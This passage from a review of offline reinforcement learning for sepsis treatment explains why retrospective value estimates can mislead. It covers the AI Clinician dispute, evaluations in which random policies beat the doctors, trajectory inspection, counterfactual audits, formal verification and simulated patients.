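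There is good evidence that hyperparameters change what a policy recommends and its value. In the simulator studies, the values were true rather than estimated, so a badly chosen policy did lose more simulated patients. But Tang and Wiens, Nie and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues measured outcomes or estimated value, and none counted hazardous recommendations. A policy can lose value by being slightly too cautious with thousands of patients, without giving any of them a dangerous dose.

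The diabetes study by Nambiar and colleagues measured the effect of tuning most directly. Cutting the penalty on rare treatments to a tenth of its value barely raised violations of the age rule. Lu and colleagues found more worrying patterns of harm, but the worst came from a missing feature. Poor tuning plausibly causes unsafe recommendations, but the present evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for a poor state or a loss with no penalty for the hazard.

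A team could test with little effort whether tuning affects safety by training policies on one dataset across a grid of settings and seeds, then counting each policy's hazardous decisions. It could count, for example, the four types of hazard that Festor and colleagues defined, along with vasopressor changes above 0.75 µg/kg/min. Counting needs only the policy's recommendations, so it avoids most of the uncertainty of off-policy evaluation. If the counts varied widely between settings or seeds, tuning would matter for safety, and the team could discard the most hazardous policies before ranking the rest by value. It would have to reserve some types of hazard for the final check, because the search could otherwise favour a policy that avoids the counted hazards by recommending token doses of norepinephrine.

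## Why retrospective evaluation can miss these faults

Choosing between policies by estimated value works only if the estimates are roughly right. Researchers usually calculate them from patients held out of training, which guards against a policy that has merely memorised its training records. It does not guard against faults that affect both the training and held-out data, which normally come from the same hospital and use the same features, time steps and reward.

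### Faults that training and evaluation share

In the earlier example, patients with a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg all shared the same state, although half were improving and half were deteriorating. Doctors gave norepinephrine to 10% of the improving patients and 90% of the deteriorating ones. The learned policy withheld it from everyone because untreated patients had an average return of 79.

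Weighted importance sampling (WIS) evaluates this policy on the untreated patients in the test set. Doctors left half of the patients in the state untreated, so each untreated patient gets the same weight and the estimate is again 79. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) averages the same outcomes and gives the same estimate.

| | Value | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, as estimated by WIS or FQE | 79 | 89.5% |
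| Doctors' care | 52.5 | 76.3% |
| Policy, in reality | 35 | 67.5% |

The policy appears to save 13 more patients in every hundred, but about 9 more would actually die. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The faults of a coarse reward also carry over from training to evaluation. If the reward leaves out kidney injury, the evaluation does too, so the policy with the most sudden vasopressor changes could have the highest estimated value. The choice of time step also carries over, as the inflated FQE estimates on binned diabetes data showed. Poor tuning is easier to detect because a badly fitted network tends to choose treatments with worse recorded outcomes. A separately trained evaluation model can detect this, although it measures lost value, not hazards.

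Statistical significance does not protect against a shared fault. In the stroke registry, Rhee found that a policy's estimated improvement over the doctors was just significant with a standard reward (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward for neurological deterioration lowered the p-value to 0.0002, which a reader could have taken as strong evidence of benefit. But when Rhee evaluated five families of algorithms on one common reward, none showed a positive effect.

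Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, suggest three questions for anyone reading such a study. Did the model have every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients did the evaluation really use? Will the policy behave as intended on new patients? The first question covers missing features and confounding, and the third covers poor rewards, errors in data processing and changes in medical practice. For example, a reward for reaching a blood pressure target could teach a policy to give harmful amounts of vasopressor.

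### Which patients decide the estimate

When the evaluation of a sepsis policy rests on only 25 equally weighted patients, as in the 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues, one more death among them raises estimated mortality by 4 percentage points. That is more than the whole benefit Raghu and colleagues estimated for their first policy.

Those 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group. WIS can be expected to favor short records. If doctors and the policy agree on 70% of decisions, a 4-step record has a 24% chance of matching the policy at every step, and a 13-step record has a 1% chance. The patients who are hardest to treat tend to need many decisions, so the estimate includes almost none of them.

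A more cautious policy helps only a little. When the researchers evaluated one that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, 167 patients had nonzero weight, and their records averaged 6 steps.

Estimates that don't use importance weights can be just as misleading. The team also used a model of how patients move between states to estimate their policy's value, and got about 70 on a scale from −100 to 100. But with their discount factor of 0.95 and records of average length, even a policy that saved every patient would score only about 51.

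The plot of mortality against the gap between recommended and recorded doses, which reassured Jia and colleagues, is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for policies of random treatment and no treatment, and the curves looked very similar to the learned policy's, with no distinguishable difference for vasopressors.

The plot mainly shows that sicker patients receive more norepinephrine and die more often. If a policy recommends none, the gap equals the dose the patient received, so mortality rises with the gap. Most learned recommendations are small compared with the highest doses doctors give, so the gap is still close to the dose received.

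### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician's own published results, never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' care in most of its 500 models. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

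They then built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both drugs, using 1-hour steps. About 40% of these patients had died, and the best policy's estimated value corresponded to a mortality of 30%. Yet for one patient they plotted, the policy recommended no treatment for 15 hours, although mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of that time. Jeter and colleagues argued that importance sampling hides such failures. If a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the estimated value of the doctors' care, but not that of a policy that would have treated the patient differently. They also criticised the 4-hour steps and the lack of any reward for restoring blood pressure.

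The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a different and much smaller group of patients. They called the plotted patient cherry-picked, and noted that the real doctors had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 for over ten hours with little change in vasopressor dose. They accepted that 4-hour steps were coarse, but defended the survival reward by citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival.

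They agreed that WIS overestimates how well a no-drug policy performs, but denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with the recorded 22.5%.

The developers are right that one patient treated by another model is little evidence about theirs, but their defence of the evaluation is weaker. A policy can use more vasopressor overall and still match the doctors' decisions mainly in mildly ill patients with short stays, and the developers' reply doesn't report which patients received the most weight. The simulation shows that the model reproduces the care it learned from, which is much easier than predicting the effect of different care. Neither side thought the system was ready for patients. Komorowski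 and colleagues described it as a proof of concept, far from a finished medical device.

### When random treatment outscores the doctors

Luo and colleagues followed up the suspicious no-drug result with a systematic test. They compared ten policies: four trained by reinforcement learning, one trained to imitate doctors, and five simple baselines, including random doses, no drugs and the maximum dose of both drugs for everyone. They used three rewards, nine measures and 13 groups of patients (the whole test set and 12 subgroups). With five random seeds, this gave 17,550 evaluations.

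Five of the measures estimate value, four with versions of WIS and one with a doubly robust estimator. The other four measure how closely a policy's doses match the doctors'. The rewards were survival alone, Raghu and colleagues' formula with SOFA and lactate, and one based on NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated mainly from vital signs. The NEWS2 reward subtracts up to 1 point at each step, depending on the score, and another point for death, so the best possible total is zero.

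The strangest results came with the NEWS2 reward. The doctors' recorded average was −4.39.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline called "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| Standard Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
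| Maximum dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Under ordinary WIS, random dosing scores higher than the doctors and three of the four reinforcement learning policies. Under a version of WIS that resamples the patients, random dosing scores −4.40, about the same as the doctors. The doubly robust estimates are worse. Giving every patient the maximum dose ranks second, and the imitation policy scores −0.36, although a policy that copies the doctors should score close to their −4.39.

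The policy that ranked first also depended on the reward. Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy ranked first on a measure. The standard Q-network did so most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning did so most often with the survival reward. With the SOFA and lactate reward, imitation ranked first more often than any reinforcement learning policy. Researchers who used only one reward and one measure could therefore have recommended almost any of these methods.

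Luo and colleagues trace much of the trouble with WIS to the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices. WIS divides by these probabilities, so the smallest have the most influence, and these were often the least accurate. If doctors choose a treatment 4% of the time and the model estimates 2%, the weight on that patient's record doubles. The team tried a standard correction that adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies, but it pushed more of them towards zero and made the largest weights even larger. Some simple baselines still scored higher than the doctors under each of the three rewards.

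They also found a subgroup in which conservative Q-learning looked much better than the doctors, with a WIS estimate of −1.90 against −3.41. They see this as a sign that reinforcement learning can help particular patients. This interpretation is too generous because it relies on the measure they had just shown to be unreliable. In addition, they defined the subgroup by how quickly patients improved during their stay, which depends partly on the treatment.

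A simple baseline, such as random dosing, is most useful for detecting a faulty evaluation. If random dosing scores higher than the doctors, the evaluation is probably faulty, but a lower score doesn't rule out a fault that happens to favour the learned policy.

Pei and colleagues remove one source of error from these weights. A language model normally writes free text, so the probability of each treatment it might recommend is unknown. Their system limits the model to codes for 25 treatments and calculates an exact probability for each. The doctors' probabilities are still estimates. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the policy's doubly robust value was 0.214 above the doctors' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and the FQE estimate agreed. Both estimates rely on the same records and on survival as the outcome, so their agreement doesn't rule out confounding. The system also writes a rationale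 for each recommendation, but only after choosing the treatment, so the rationale can help a doctor check the facts but isn't evidence of why the system chose that dose.

### Simulated courses beside the medical notes

Other checks examine a policy's recommendations instead of estimating its value. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions. They used its model to simulate what would happen to particular patients under the learned policy, and compared the results with the patients' real courses and medical notes.

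They chose patients in two ways. First, they looked for states in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave. In 15 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. One of these states occurred 632 times in the training data. In that state, doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, while the policy recommended 848 mL and a moderate vasopressor dose. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment six times, just above the AI Clinician's cut-off of five.

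This finding qualifies the developers' reply to Jeter and colleagues, in which they wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest treatments that doctors almost never gave. They based this on the 513 of 750 states in which more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it.

One patient in the unusual state was recovering well from heart surgery. Her notes mentioned signs of fluid in the lungs, and doctors had already reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both, risking fluid overload. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. In reality, doctors wean a patient off vasopressors and watch for problems before the patient leaves intensive care.

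The second method was to look for patients whose predicted outcome was far better than the real one. One such patient survived in all five simulations but had in fact died of respiratory failure, probably from a combination of lung disease, pneumonia and lung cancer. The model's state contained vital signs, laboratory results and similar measurements, so it could not reflect a tumour described only in the notes.

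Ji and colleagues found that the model was generally biased towards discharge, and linked this to how earlier studies had prepared the data. Those studies added a final step to survival or death wherever a record stopped, so a patient who was still on norepinephrine then and went home two weeks later appears to move straight from the drug to survival. The researchers also suggest that the policy's preference for high vasopressor doses may come from small samples.

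Trajectory inspection is good at exposing missing features and faults in the training data because the notes contain information that the model lacks. It can also reveal a reward that encourages strange treatment. It is poor at showing how common a problem is, since a doctor can read only a few cases and the selection favours extreme ones. The first method selects for overtreatment, so it would miss a patient whose low blood pressure the policy left untreated. A doctor may also struggle to recognise poor tuning or a faulty training loss from a few simulated patients.

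### Changing one measurement at a time

A counterfactual audit hypothetically changes a patient's measurements and checks whether the recommended dose moves in a sensible direction. Ren and Liao (2026) tested two sepsis models this way in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. MedDT learns to predict the doctors' doses from measurements, earlier doses and the total reward still to come. HCT-RL does not take earlier doses as input, and its training combines imitation with conservative Q-learning.

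| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value by FQE | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Treatment as lactate rises | Falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises by about 10% |

MedDT looked better by the usual measures. Ren and Liao audited it by setting lactate to each of 15 levels throughout a patient's 24-hour history and leaving everything else unchanged. MedDT recommended less treatment as lactate rose, although higher lactate normally calls for more support.

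Their abstract describes this as a reduction in vasopressors, but the lactate audit combines fluids and vasopressors in one number, so the fall could come from either. A separate audit measured vasopressors alone, first with only blood pressure lowered, then with heart rate and lactate raised as well. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case. MedDT responded almost identically in both cases on MIMIC-III, and on MIMIC-IV it recommended less vasopressor for the sicker version of the patient. The vasopressor audit is stronger evidence of a dangerous vasopressor response than the lactate result.

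Ren and Liao blame records that don't label when doctors withdrew treatment from dying patients. These patients often have high lactate, so a model may learn to recommend less treatment when lactate is high. This explanation is plausible but untested. Retraining MedDT without the patients whose treatment doctors had probably withdrawn would have tested it directly. HCT-RL differs from MedDT in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show which change mattered.

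The altered patients can also be unrealistic. A person whose lactate has been extremely high for a day would rarely have an otherwise unchanged chart, so the model may be responding to a combination absent from its training data. The third audit adds noise to creatinine, which the researchers treat as irrelevant to the dose, but creatinine measures kidney function and could reasonably affect how much fluid a patient should get.

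This kind of audit can expose a wrong dose response caused by confounded data, missing features, a poor reward or bad tuning, but it doesn't identify which of these is the cause. It also covers only the responses chosen for testing. HCT-RL passed even though its inputs don't include earlier doses. A policy without data on whether a patient is already on norepinephrine may change the dose abruptly, and the lactate and blood pressure audits would not detect that. Ren and Liao also report these two audits for only one training run of each model, so results from several runs would help.

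### Exact answers about a modelled patient

Formal verification calculates probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from sampled simulations. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. The COOL-MC software finds every state that a modelled patient could reach under a trained policy. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability of any event that the designer defines.

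Gross illustrates the idea with a tiny model. From the first state, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. From the second state, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The chance of survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. An alternative first treatment leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so the chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. The model checker does this kind of calculation for hundreds of states.

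Verification could improve on how Jia and colleagues counted sudden vasopressor changes, because each state in a verified model follows from the policy's own previous choice. A designer could label every state with its recommended dose and calculate the exact probability that a patient ever goes from no vasopressor to the top dose in one step. This hazard is defined independently of the reward, so the calculation would expose it even if a coarse reward or an unsuitable training loss had allowed it.

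Gross also removed or shuffled the policy's inputs to see which affected its decisions. The policy achieved the best possible patient survival in the benchmark, but it relied mainly on past doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. An evaluation based on survival would not have revealed this reliance. Gross warns that such a policy might fail on new patients.

This result calls for caution because the benchmark gives the policy only one set of typical measurements for each of its 716 states. The policy may simply be using past doses to tell those states apart. That would be harmless in the benchmark but could be dangerous for a real patient whose doses and condition don't fit the usual pattern.

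Verification can't detect errors in the model. The checker calculates exact probabilities, but it treats the made-up outcomes that the benchmark uses for rare treatments the same as recorded ones. Errors from confounding, missing features and misleading time steps also remain in the transition probabilities.

### Simulated patients in continuous time

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of these faults, the fixed time step. Its simulator can predict a patient's condition after any interval, so a policy can choose both the size of a dose and how long to continue it. For sepsis, the simulator uses MIMIC-III records, six measurements and three continuous treatment controls. A neural network makes these predictions by combining simple equations for the body's response with corrections learned from the data, plus random noise that grows with the interval.

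MedGym is well suited to testing time steps, training losses and hyperparameters. Researchers can train policies with different settings and observe the results in the same simulated patients, without importance weights. They can also generate a fixed set of records from the simulator, train an offline policy on it and let that policy treat the simulated patients. In the experiments, the timing of treatment and how closely a policy was tailored to individual patients both materially affected performance.

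The benchmark also reports safety separately from reward. The sepsis reward depends on an approximation of the SOFA score and a penalty for vasopressor use, while the safety measure tracks lactate over the whole course. A policy that earned reward by withholding vasopressors could therefore still be rated unsafe if lactate rose, but the safety measure would not detect a brief collapse in blood pressure that left lactate unchanged.

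The simulator's main limit is realism. Wang and colleagues train each patient's model on that patient's record alone. If the patient never received a high dose of norepinephrine, the record doesn't show how they would respond to one, so the prediction has to rely on the simplified equations and the network's extrapolation. Confounding in the records can also carry over into the simulator. If it makes a drug look harmful, a policy that avoids the drug will do well with every simulated patient.

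Researchers can still use such a simulator to study missing features and confounding if they introduce the fault themselves. Oberst and Sontag did this by hiding glucose from the policy but not from the simulated doctors. In MedGym, a team could hide one of the six measurements in the same way before training an offline policy, then compare the policy's estimated value with what happens to the simulated patients. The comparison would show how badly an evaluation fails when the fault is known, but not whether a particular hospital's records contain that fault.
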